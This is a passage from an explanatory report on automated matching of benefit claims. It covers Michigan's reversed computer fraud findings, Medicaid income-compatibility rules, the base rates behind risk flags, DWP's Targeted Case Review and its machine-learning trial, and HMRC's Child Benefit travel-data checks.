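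A fraud accusation also cost claimants much more than an ordinary overpayment. State law set penalties of 400 per cent (Associated Press, 2017), so a claimant accused of taking US$1,000 might have to repay it plus a US$4,000 penalty. Claimants complained in FOX 17 (2016) that the state had taken money from their wages and tax refunds.

### How many findings the state reversed

The agency reviewed its findings in stages under pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress. The published rates differ because they come from different stages of the review. Associated Press (2017) gives the number of cases in the first stage, and SBAM, a small business association in Michigan, gives the final breakdown.

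| Result published | Findings by computer alone | Findings with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 93% of 22,427 reversed | Not yet reviewed |
| May 2017 | No new figure | 44% reversed, with about half of 28,000 reviewed |
| August 2017 | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

The final rates are better for comparison because they cover the whole review. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the final 40,195, the agency reversed only about 75 per cent of the computer-only findings that it added later. The 93 per cent figure therefore seems to come from an unusually bad batch. The total number of cases also rose from about 53,600 to 62,784, while the group with staff involvement shrank, so the agency probably reclassified some cases.

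Altogether the agency reversed 43,928 findings, about 70 per cent, and promised US$20.8 million in refunds. Not everyone whose finding was reversed had paid. In the cases with staff involvement, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of the reversals it had made by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

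The error rate was 85 per cent without human involvement and 44 per cent with it, but this does not show that human involvement halved the rate, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staffed cases as ones that also involved contact with the claimant. People the agency reached may have differed from those who never saw a letter. Investigators may also have received the cases with the strongest evidence.

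WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) notes that the review covered only people with a fraud penalty who had not appealed. Both groups therefore exclude anyone who appealed and won, and anyone an investigator cleared at the start, since there was no fraud finding to review. The second omission could hide most of the good that staff did.

Suppose that 100 accusations reach investigators and 85 of them are wrong, the same share as in the computer-only group. If the investigators dismiss 73 of the wrong ones and uphold everything else, 12 wrong findings and 15 right ones remain:

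12 ÷ (12 + 15) ≈ 44%

On these assumptions, staff caught 86 per cent of the false accusations. But the error rate would also be 44 per cent if investigators had received more accurate accusations, with only 44 in every 100 wrong, and upheld them all. The published rates are consistent with both explanations, and with many in between.

A reversal does not prove that the claimant was innocent. An agency can withdraw a fraud finding because the file contains no evidence of intent, even if the claimant was overpaid. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions while a congressman and the press watched, so it may have reversed some doubtful cases that it would once have defended.

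Even so, 44 per cent is a very high reversal rate for accusations that carry a fourfold penalty. The agency reversed about 9,900 findings in which staff had some involvement. One reason it gave was that the claimant had not been overpaid, so there could be no fraud. Staff could have discovered this by recalculating the benefit from the correct weekly wages. Some may have had only a minor part in the case, or no access to the payroll details. Staff also began with an accusation already on the screen, and reviewers tend to defer to those.

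By May 2017, Michigan had stopped using the software to issue fraud findings, and employees investigated and decided the cases. The agency also agreed to delay collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's announcement of a lawsuit settlement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). A new state law prohibits fraud findings without human verification. The law would have kept the agency from issuing the 40,195 computer-only findings without that verification, but many of the 22,589 others might have met the requirement, depending on what counts as verification.

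## Choosing which discrepancies to follow up

Michigan's law requires a person to verify every fraud finding, but no agency has enough staff to investigate every income discrepancy. Before Robodebt, Australia's DHS could review only a small share of its matches. Managers must therefore decide which records to compare, how large a difference is worth asking about, whether to ask before or after paying benefits, and how to select cases for review.

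### Which records to compare

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has unusually detailed rules on which discrepancies to follow up. States run the programme under the supervision of the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's guidance to states, *Financial Eligibility Verification Requirements and Flexibilities* (2024), lists factors that affect how useful a record is, including its accuracy, its age, how much income it covers and how easily staff can get it.

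These qualities often conflict. State wage data covers all the employers that report to the state, but usually arrives one or two quarters late. Federal tax returns cover more kinds of income but are even older. Commercial payroll services can be more up to date, but they charge a fee. CMS does not let a state dismiss wage data just because it is old, and the state must try electronic records before it asks an applicant for payslips.

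States can rank their data sources and check them in order. A state might start with wage data and check tax data only if the wage data don't match the income the applicant reported. This saves applicants paperwork, but a state that keeps checking until it finds a match will accept a few people whose latest wages are over the limit. CMS therefore expects states to have a reasonable basis for preferring one record to another, and to document that basis.

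If an applicant reports a job at one company and the wage data shows pay from another, she may have two jobs, or she may have left the second company months ago. CMS allows the state to add the two wages, ask her about them, or rely on the more recent record. The state must not add two records of pay from the same employer, which is double counting that could happen under Robodebt.

### How large a difference matters

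Medicaid uses a test called reasonable compatibility to decide which discrepancies to follow up. If the applicant's stated income and the income in the data are both at or below the limit, the state generally has to accept them as compatible and cannot ask for proof of income.

*A Reasonable Compatibility Examples*, from Arizona's Medicaid agency (AHCCCS), describes a single man of 40 who applied in January 2014 and stated that he earned $1,150 a month. The state's data showed $1,220. The income limit was $1,274, so he qualified on either figure, and the $70 difference did not need an explanation.

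A state can also accept small differences that cross the limit. The table below uses a limit of $1,669.15 a month, the 2024 figure for a single adult in CMS's examples, and a tolerance of 10 per cent of the applicant's stated income. The first two rows use CMS's figures, and the others are invented.

| Stated income | Income in data | No tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | $1,625 | Accept | Accept |
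| $1,660 | $1,700 | Ask | Accept |
| $1,500 | $1,700 | Ask | Ask |
| $600 | $1,650 | Accept | Accept |

In the last row, the figures are $1,050 apart, but the state still accepts them because both are under the limit. It may ask questions if the data shows a different employer or if the applicant claimed to have no wages. In the second row, a state without a tolerance would request proof over a difference of only $40. The drawback of a tolerance is that an applicant who states $1,660 could get coverage even if the data shows as much as $1,826.

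When the figures fail the test, the state must ask for an explanation or documents before it decides. Many states list common explanations, such as a lost job or reduced hours, as tick boxes on the form. *Reasonable Compatibility*, the Missouri Family Support Division's instructions for staff, limits requests for proof to the household member whose income failed the test. An applicant who never replies can still be refused, so the test only reduces the number of people who face this risk.

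Reasonable compatibility works well for Medicaid because everyone under the limit qualifies for coverage. In a benefit with a taper, almost any difference in income changes the payment. A £25 discrepancy in a Universal Credit claimant's wages changes her award by £13.75 a month, unless both figures are below her work allowance or both are high enough to reduce her award to zero. An agency would therefore do better to base its tolerance on the change in the award than on the difference in earnings.

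### Before or after payment

An agency that checks income before it pays can prevent a debt, but the claimant has to wait for the money. Medicaid lets states enrol people based on their stated income and check it afterwards. This option applies only to new applications, and a state cannot use it if it already holds data that fails the test and suggests the person is ineligible.

DWP checks some requests for Universal Credit advances before paying them. An advance is a loan for people who cannot manage until their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that estimates the risk of fraud in each request. A wrong payment may be hard to recover, but wrongly flagging a request delays money for someone who has just said they cannot pay their bills.

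If both income figures would entitle the claimant to some payment, the agency can compromise by paying the lower amount while it investigates the difference. When Sarah's employer overstated her pay, for example, DWP could have paid the reduced award of £275 on time and investigated the other £495. She would still have been short of money, so the investigation would have needed to be quick.

### Rule, risk score or random sample

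Selection by rule is the easiest method to explain. Under powers that DWP began using in October 2026, banks must look for accounts that may break certain benefit rules. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives two published examples: savings above £16,000 on Universal Credit, and more than four weeks apparently spent abroad on Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. DWP states in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing" and cannot by itself decide anyone's entitlement. A rule finds only the problems its designers thought of, and people who learn the threshold can stay just below it.

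A risk score combines many facts about a claim into an estimate of how likely the claim is to be wrong. The advances model, trained on past cases, produces such a score. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review, which is at most about £700 a request. It added that wider improvements to its controls had prevented much more fraud indirectly.

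Random selection finds fewer errors per review, but it is the only one of these methods that can show how many errors the others miss. It can also find kinds of errors that nobody has written a rule for.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Its software flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones. That makes 4,000 wrong claims and 9,500 correct ones, so about 70 per cent of the flagged claims are correct.

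| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct claims | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 13,500 | 86,500 | 100,000 |

The software selects 13,500 claims, and the share of them that are wrong is:

4,000 ÷ 13,500 ≈ 30%

About 70 per cent of the people whom staff contact have correct claims. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. This is the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong. If the base rate were 1 per cent instead of 5, the same software would flag 800 wrong claims and 9,900 correct ones, and only about 7 per cent of its flags would be right.

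The flag is still useful. If staff reviewed 13,500 randomly chosen claims, they would expect to find 675 errors, compared with 4,000 in the same number of flagged claims. But a flag doesn't establish that a claim is wrong. If the agency stopped payment on every flagged claim until staff had checked it, 9,500 households would wait for money they were owed.

Outside income checking, DWP uses software to find messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* gives the software's recall, the share of urgent messages it finds, as 79.7 per cent, and its precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent, as 15.3 per cent. The department comments that "low precision is expected for this rare outcome". A member of staff can read a wrongly flagged message in a few minutes, but a false income flag might leave a claimant looking for old payslips for a fortnight,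 so an agency should want higher precision before it uses income flags.

### Moving the threshold

When a system gives claims risk scores, managers choose how high a claim must score before staff review it. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two rows use made-up but plausible rates for the same 100,000 claims.

| Threshold | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed |
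|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,500 (90%) | 19,000 (20%) | 23,500 | 19% | 500 |
| Middle | 4,000 (80%) | 9,500 (10%) | 13,500 | 30% | 1,000 |
| High | 3,000 (60%) | 2,850 (3%) | 5,850 | 51% | 2,000 |

At the high threshold, about half the flags are right, but the agency misses 2,000 errors. Lowering the threshold to the middle setting adds 7,650 reviews and finds 1,000 more errors, or about one for every eight extra reviews. Lowering it again adds another 10,000 reviews and finds 500 more errors, or one for every 20. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much money is at stake in each error, what a review costs the agency, and the burden it puts on the claimant. The table counts a £5 error and a £500 error equally.

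The choice of threshold also depends on staffing. If the agency can do only 6,000 reviews a year, a low threshold gives it a queue of 17,500 unexamined flags, and it may be tempted to clear the queue as DHS did.

### Underpayments that nobody looks for

The example also treats overpayments and underpayments alike, which many selection methods do not. Suppose that 3,500 of the 5,000 wrong claims are overpaid and 1,500 are underpaid, and that the agency flags a claim when recorded pay is higher than the pay used to set the award. If this picks up 80 per cent of the overpaid claims, staff will see 2,800. Underpaid claims should be no more likely than correct ones to be flagged, so if 10 per cent of each are flagged, staff will see 150 underpaid claims and miss 1,350.

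The agency's results would not show this. The agency would report thousands of overpayments and few underpayments, and might conclude that underpayments are rare. A model trained on those results would then learn to flag more overpayments.

Medicaid's rules have a similar gap. If an applicant states an income above the limit, the state does not have to check the data. Suppose he adds up his wages wrongly and states $1,700, which is over the limit, when he actually earns $1,600, which is under it. The state may refuse him even if it has checked the data and he appears to qualify. If he had stated $1,600 when he actually earned $1,700, the same rules would have required the state to ask him about the discrepancy.

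Underpayments in the UK are large enough to justify checking for them as well as for overpayments. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a summary of an inquiry by MPs, puts underpayments caused by official error at £1.2 billion across all benefits in 2024–25. The committee found that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had concentrated on claimants' errors, not officials', in its work on the causes of fraud and error. To find more underpayments, an agency could flag awards that fall sharply when recorded pay jumps.

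### Targeted Case Review

DWP set up its largest programme of reviews, Targeted Case Review, in 2022. It checks Universal Credit claims already in payment that DWP considers at risk of being wrong. The reviews cover things like savings and housing as well as earnings. By March 2025, about 6,000 people were working on the programme, some employed by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the results.

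| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Claims found to be wrong | 7,630 | 48,180 | 187,800 |
| Share found to be wrong | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Savings, counted when staff found the error | £37m | £230m | £901m |
| Savings, counted when DWP would have made the payment | £14m | £89m | £478m |

Over the three years, staff reviewed 1,149,940 claims. They found errors in 243,600, or 21 per cent, and nothing wrong in the other 906,000 or so. The errors include underpayments, which DWP does not separate in these results.

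The total saving is £1,168 million by one method and £581 million by the other. Both include future overpayments that DWP expects to have prevented, so they depend on an assumption about how long each error would have lasted. If staff correct an overpayment of £100 a month and DWP assumes it would have continued for a year, the first method counts £1,200 at once and the second counts £100 each month. If the claimant would have reported the mistake two months later anyway, the true saving is £200.

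DWP now claims savings of £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, though it is unclear which method produces this figure. Its savings target has risen much faster, from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* from the National Audit Office (NAO). The NAO also found that savings to March 2025 were 11 per cent above DWP's forecast, while the share of claims found to be wrong was lower than forecast.

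The falling share could mean DWP started with the riskiest claims and is now working through lower-risk ones, much as DHS had already reviewed its most promising files before Robodebt. The average saving per review, counted when staff found the error, also fell, from about £1,530 in the first year to £980 in the third.

DWP's own random sample found about 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims overpaid in 2025–26, and another 2 underpaid. Reviews of claims chosen for their risk should find errors more often, but in 2024–25 they found them in 20 per cent of cases. The years differ, and reviewers working on the random sample may check more thoroughly. They also usually count a claimant who stops responding as a fraud case. But either the selection is not much better than chance, or the reviews are missing errors that a more thorough check would find.

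The process can be demanding for claimants. In September 2026, the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School published a report on it, *Millions Reviewed*, with the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice charity. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów*, the report found that people have 14 days to provide evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, and may lose their benefit if they do not. The researchers want DWP to explain why it has chosen someone, ask for fewer documents, and review no one more than once a year. They cite the 21 per cent figure as evidence that hundreds of thousands of people are reviewed unnecessarily.

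"Unnecessarily" is a little strong, because DWP cannot know in advance which claims are correct, and even a good selection method will flag some correct ones. But a low success rate is a good reason to make each review less burdensome. The government has meanwhile expanded the programme, extending it to 2031 and adding reviews of Pension Credit, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

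### The machine-learning trial

In November 2026 it emerged that DWP was testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, said the model would help officials prioritise cases. DWP says that a member of its staff, not the model, will always decide whether to change a payment or close a claim.

A few weeks earlier, the minister Lilian Greenwood had told Parliament that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because the department does not class these reviews as fraud investigations. Civil Service World's *DWP taskforce hits £1bn savings milestone by spotting overpayments* quotes the department as saying that the reviews are not designed to detect deception. This distinction may mean little to a claimant who has 14 days to prove that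 her claim is correct.

The model could reduce the number of reviews of correct claims. If 20 per cent of claims were wrong and the model performed as well as the software in the earlier example, then out of 100,000 claims it would flag 16,000 wrong ones and 8,000 correct ones, so two-thirds of reviews would find an error. DWP has not published the trial's results. Healey said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

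Researchers and campaigners worry about bias, partly because of DWP's record. The Administrative Fairness Lab says previous DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Public Law Project makes a similar complaint about a system that checked requests for advances, in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

A risk model can be biased by how staff chose past cases for review. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claims, of which 5 per cent are wrong. Staff reviewed 4,000 claims from the first group and 1,000 from the second, and found 200 errors and 50 errors. If the developers treat every unreviewed claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 2 per cent in the first group and 0.5 per cent in the second. The model will rate the first group as four times as risky, although the true rates are equal. Training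 it on claims selected for review at random would avoid this.

The model may flag one group more often because that group makes more errors, perhaps because its rules are more complicated, so a higher flag rate does not prove bias. A fairer test compares how often the model flags people in each group whose claims turn out to be correct. Greenwood did not provide referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, such as age, disability or race, when asked. DWP also keeps some of the model's criteria confidential so that people cannot exploit them, which makes the model harder for outsiders to test.

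Having staff make the final decision does not solve this problem. Someone with a correct claim still has to find the documents, and reviewers may defer to the model's choice, a tendency known as automation bias.

### Tools for finding SNAP errors before payment

US states are buying software for a similar purpose in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, which they run largely with federal money. Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions* explains that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal law of July 2025, ties the share of benefits a state must fund to its payment error rate. Errors could now cost states a lot of money.

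Michigan began using AI to increase the number of SNAP cases it can review, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An official in New York City told reporters that AI helps identify mismatches in calculations before someone processes a case, according to an article carried by ArcaMax. Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor* that Florida's legislative leaders set aside $4 million for a contract. The software company SAS advertises a product that it says can calculate a state's error rate more accurately and identify ways to reduce mistakes and fraud.

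No published results appear to show that any of these tools works. Neither the states nor the vendors seem to have reported how many errors the software finds, how many correct cases it flags, or whether it has reduced payment error rates. Marketplace describes states as spending millions of dollars on "untested" systems. Michigan's larger number of reviews does not show that the software works, since DWP's reviews also multiplied while the share that found an error fell.

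The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, a civil rights group, has asked the state for its evidence. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the group wants to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on applications that are complicated or come from people whose first language is not English. The group also worries that the new financial rules give states an incentive to wrongly refuse benefits.

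A state could test fairly cheaply whether the flags reduce errors by running the software on every new application but showing staff the flags in only half of them, chosen at random. Experienced reviewers would check a sample from each half without knowing which was which. If 10 per cent of decisions were wrong without the flags and 8 per cent with them, the tool would have prevented 200 errors in every 10,000 cases. The state should also count wrongful refusals and delays, because otherwise a tool that only made staff more reluctant to pay could look like a success.

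In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying such systems in small counties before using them statewide. She also suggests watching for a sudden drop in the number of people found eligible, which may mean the software needs correcting.

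## Checking the income figure before changing a payment

A flag gives staff a reason to look at a claim, but they still have to find out which record is right before they change the payment. Suppose an official notices that Sarah's employer, which usually reports £1,000, has reported £1,900 for June. Her award is about to fall from £770 to £275. The extra £900 could be overtime, a bonus, another person's wages or a typing mistake, and the official has about a week to find out.

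### Identify the person, the job and the difference

The official first checks that the pay belongs to Sarah. Her National Insurance number, name, date of birth and address should all match. A different name or address may only mean that she has married or moved.

The job needs its own check. The record may list a parent company or an agency as the employer, so Sarah might not recognise the name for a job she does have. Even if she recognises the name, she might no longer work there. Start and leaving dates help when the employer has filled them in.

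The official then writes to Sarah, explaining which figures disagree, for example: "Your employer reported net pay of £1,900 on 16 June. In May it reported £1,000. If the June figure is right, your next payment will be £275 instead of £770." Sarah can respond to these figures, but if the letter said only that her income did not match the agency's records, she would have to guess what to send.

Writing out the difference also shows whether the two figures measure the same thing. One may be gross pay and the other net, or one may cover a year and the other a fortnight, as happened under Robodebt. If the difference would not change the award, the reviewer may not need to contact anyone.

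### Ask the claimant

It makes sense to ask Sarah before asking her employer. She knows whether she worked extra hours or started a second job, and asking her does not reveal to anyone else that she claims benefits.

Her answer is better evidence of why the figures differ than of the exact amount she was paid. People forget dates and confuse gross with net pay, and she would gain from a lower figure. She may also accept a wrong figure because she assumes the agency knows better, so "What were you paid in June, and when?" is a better question than "Can you confirm that you were paid £1,900?" If she answers by telephone, the official should read the note back to her.

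### Ask the employer about amount, pay date and dates worked

The employer can usually say how much it paid, when it paid and which days the pay was for. The official should ask about all three because any of them can be wrong when the others are right. If £900 of the June payment was back pay for work in March, the amount and pay date would both be correct, but the payment would be a poor guide to what Sarah will earn in July. In Martin's case in Michigan, a list of the days she worked would have shown why her weekly figures differed from her employer's.

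An employer may simply repeat its own mistake. If a payroll clerk reads £1,900 from the same screen that produced the tax report, the agency has two copies of one piece of evidence. Suppose that the payroll figure is wrong in 30 of 100 discrepancies, and that employers who are asked to confirm it repeat the wrong figure in 24 of those 30. They also confirm the 70 correct figures. The share of confirmed figures that are wrong is:

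24 ÷ (24 + 70) ≈ 26%

The rate was 30 per cent before anyone contacted the employers, so the confirmations provided very little evidence. These rates are invented, but they show why the official should ask the employer to check the timesheet and the bank transfer, and to list the payments before seeing the agency's figure. An employer may also have a reason to mislead the official if it pays some wages in cash or reports fewer hours than people work.

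Contacting an employer can harm the claimant even when the employer's answer clears her. Her manager may learn that she receives benefits, or assume that she is under investigation for fraud. Under US federal rules for SNAP, staff should disclose only what they need to get the information, avoid revealing that the household has applied for SNAP, and not suggest that anyone is suspected of wrongdoing. This is hard to do in a letter with the benefit agency's name at the top. Sarah might prefer to get the correction herself, and the official should give her that chance unless there is a reason not to.

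### Compare payslips and bank statements

A payslip shows gross pay, deductions and usually the total for the tax year so far. Sarah has had three paydays since the tax year began in April, so her June payslip should show a total of £3,000 before deductions. If it shows £3,900, the mistake is in the payroll and the employer will have to correct it. If it shows £3,000, something probably went wrong in the report to HMRC.

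Payslips come from the payroll software, so they can repeat its errors. A bank statement is more independent. A credit of £1,000 on 16 June would be strong evidence that Sarah did not receive £1,900, although her employer could have paid the rest in cash or into another account. The statement does not show which days she worked, or whether part of the payment was repaid expenses. It also reveals a good deal about her private life, so the official should ask only for the June wage entry.

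Payslips and bank records are most useful together. A £1,000 payslip and a £1,000 bank credit on the same date would usually be enough to reject the £1,900 figure, even if the employer never replied.

### Decide and record the reasons

The official has to decide which amount the evidence supports, and for which dates. If the documents establish the amount but not the dates, the official should keep asking about the dates. Whether Sarah did anything wrong is a separate question, and a difference between two figures is not enough to answer it.

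A useful record might read: "RTI shows £1,900 for 16 June. Payslip and bank credit both show £1,000. Employer says clerk entered wrong amount. Used £1,000." The record should also include any evidence against that figure and the name of the person who decided. If Sarah later challenges the decision, she and the next official can use these details to see where it might be wrong, which they couldn't do if the record said only "Income verified".

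### Contacting employers or searching a payroll database

Some US agencies check wages by searching a commercial database. The best known is The Work Number, run by the credit reporting company Equifax, which collects payroll data from employers and sells access to it. A search takes seconds and does not alert the employer that a particular person has claimed benefits. US consumer reporting law lets people see the data Equifax holds about them and dispute errors.

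The database includes only employers that supply data, and the agency usually pays for access. Its main weakness is that the data comes from payroll, so it can repeat a payroll error, just as a hurried call to the payroll office can. If the clerk typed £1,900 into the payroll system, the database will probably contain that figure too. A person at the company can check a timesheet and explain the £900, but may take weeks to reply or never reply at all.

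There seems to be little independent evidence on how the two methods compare in accuracy, response rates or cost. An agency could compare them by using both on a random sample of cases and checking the answers against payslips and bank statements. It should count the cases where the database has no record, because an accuracy rate based only on successful searches leaves those people out.

Suppose that a search costs $8 and contacting an employer costs $25 in staff time. Searching 1,000 cases first costs $8,000. If the searches settle 40 per cent of cases, the agency avoids 400 employer contacts and saves $10,000 in staff time. If they settle only 25 per cent, it saves $6,250, which is less than the searches cost. The agency breaks even at 32 per cent, which is 8 divided by 25. If staff accept wrong answers from searches, this comparison understates the cost of searching.

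### What US agencies must check before they act

United States law requires some of these steps. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, agencies must verify the results of a computer match before using them to suspend, reduce, end or deny a federal benefit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains. Agencies must also give the person a chance to contest the information.

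The detailed duty is in 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), part of the Privacy Act. Independent verification means investigating and confirming the specific information behind the decision. Where it applies, this includes:

- the amount of the income or asset
- whether the person actually had access to it for their own use
- the period or periods when they had it

Robodebt's averaged debts would have failed on the last point. The second point would matter if an employer had recorded wages it never paid.

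The agency must then send a notice of what it has found and how to contest it. Before changing a payment, it must wait until the programme's deadline for a reply has passed, or 30 days if the programme has none, unless there is a threat to public health or safety. An agency's data integrity board can waive independent verification if it has a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate, but the waiver covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency pays them, not ordinary wage data.

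The act covers matches that involve federal systems of records, so it may not apply to a state that compares its own wage file with its own benefit file. The text published by the Department of Justice also excludes some matches of tax information, including those for tax administration and for intercepting certain tax refunds. According to the Congressional Research Service, government auditors found that agencies disagreed about which matches the act covers, partly because guidance from the White House budget office was unclear.

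Under SNAP's own rules, in 7 CFR 273.2(f)(9), a state that finds wages through its income matching system generally has to verify them before it reduces or ends benefits. Staff must verify the amount and whether and when the household had access to the money, much as under the Privacy Act. They can contact the household, the employer or both. A letter to the household must describe the information and ask for a reply within 10 days. If the household doesn't reply, the state can send a notice of adverse action, and the household can request a hearing before the change takes effect.

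The Department of Labor issued guidance on unemployment benefits in October 2015, two months after Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. The guidance, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter 01-16*, treats a match as a lead to investigate. States must verify the information and give the claimant notice and a chance to respond before they decide that the claimant was overpaid. For example, a match with a directory of new hires may show that someone started a job, but not what they earned in a given week.

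None of these rules requires staff to find evidence independent of the payroll. A state might meet its duty by asking an employer to confirm the figure the employer already reported, a check that has the weakness described earlier. The claimant's main protection is then the notice, provided she understands it and still has the evidence to answer it.

### The payroll check that HMRC dropped

HMRC's Child Benefit checks in 2025 are a rare case in which the effect of a single preliminary check can be measured. HMRC was looking for claimants who had moved abroad, so the discrepancy concerned residence, not income. But its payroll records could show whether a parent was still working in the UK.

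Travel data alone was a poor basis for stopping payments, and HMRC knew this. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data came mainly from passenger details sent before departure, so it included people who never travelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other families flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin, which left no record of their return.

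In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared 200,000 Child Benefit claimants with airline data and found 4,262 who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then looked for continuing UK employment in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system. This took some judgement, because someone living abroad can still receive a UK workplace pension or be a director of a UK company. The staff removed 527 people from the list, and other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61 per cent ineligible.

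HMRC dropped the early PAYE check when it expanded the scheme. The government told Parliament that this was to streamline the process (UK Parliament, 2025). The National Audit Office adds that HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use, and thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. People at a workshop in May 2025 moved the check to the end of the process, after payments would already have stopped. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

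Between August and October, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in each one. It asked many parents to complete a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* quotes a supermarket worker flagged as living abroad, who said hers was "the kind of job that you can't really do working from Austria." A payroll check might have settled her case before she heard about it.

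| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAYE check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
| Travel data | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Payment during enquiry | Suspended at once | Suspended at once | Continues for at least a month |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July |
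| Share found ineligible | 61% | 39% | Almost half of the first 650 closed |

### The final figures and the effect of restoring the check

HMRC restored a simpler PAYE check at the end of October 2025. By mid-November, it had used the check to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically, or 22 per cent of those it had suspended. It also let parents confirm by telephone that they were eligible, without sending documents.

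The widely reported total of 17,048 restored Child Benefit claims was wrong. The figure came from HMRC's evidence to MPs, as reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026). HMRC later found that the total included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (Beyond the Vote, 2026). The corrected figures for the end of December are about 12,800 eligible cases, 1,000 ineligible and 10,000 open.

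By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases still open. So about six in ten of the suspended families were entitled to the money. HMRC backdated their payments, and by April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the missing check's effect. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 people with UK jobs before it suspended anyone, it would have opened about 18,470 enquiries. The 9,300 ineligible claims would have made up 50 per cent of them, instead of 39 per cent. The pilot rate was 61 per cent, so the missing check accounts for about half of the difference between the pilot rate and the actual rate.

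Other changes probably explain the rest. The Home Office had extended the search from one year to five, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout began. Telephone confirmation also made it easier for parents to prove their eligibility, and may have made it easier for some who had left the country to keep their benefit. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the restored PAYE check was less robust than the original and favoured claimants. The 14,400 may therefore include some families who were not entitled.

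An early check would still have missed most of the wrongly suspended families. The 5,327 families are about 37 per cent of the 14,400 who were eligible, which leaves around 9,000 whom HMRC would have had to contact. PAYE does not cover self-employment and cannot help a parent who has no job, and The Detail reports that self-employed people and people on benefits make up most cases. The exact contribution of PAYE is also uncertain. Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC could not completely separate the cases settled through PAYE from those that parents proved themselves.

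For those 9,000 families, HMRC's later change to when it suspends payments may matter more. In the second rollout, HMRC keeps paying while it waits at least a month for a reply. If it then suspends payment, it gives the parent another month before it decides. It also asks for two types of evidence instead of four, accepts documents online, and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. A parent without a PAYE record may still have to look for bank statements and old tickets, but she is still being paid while she looks.

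It is too early to say how accurate the new process is. Only about 16 per cent of the cases opened, or about 650, have closed, and cases that close early can differ from the rest. In the first rollout, 8 per cent of the cases closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41 per cent of those closed by February.

### When nobody replies

Much of that jump came from the families who had not responded and whom HMRC had treated as having left the country. On the corrected figures, about 10,000 cases were open at the end of December. By late July, another 1,600 families had been confirmed as eligible, about 16 per cent of those open cases.

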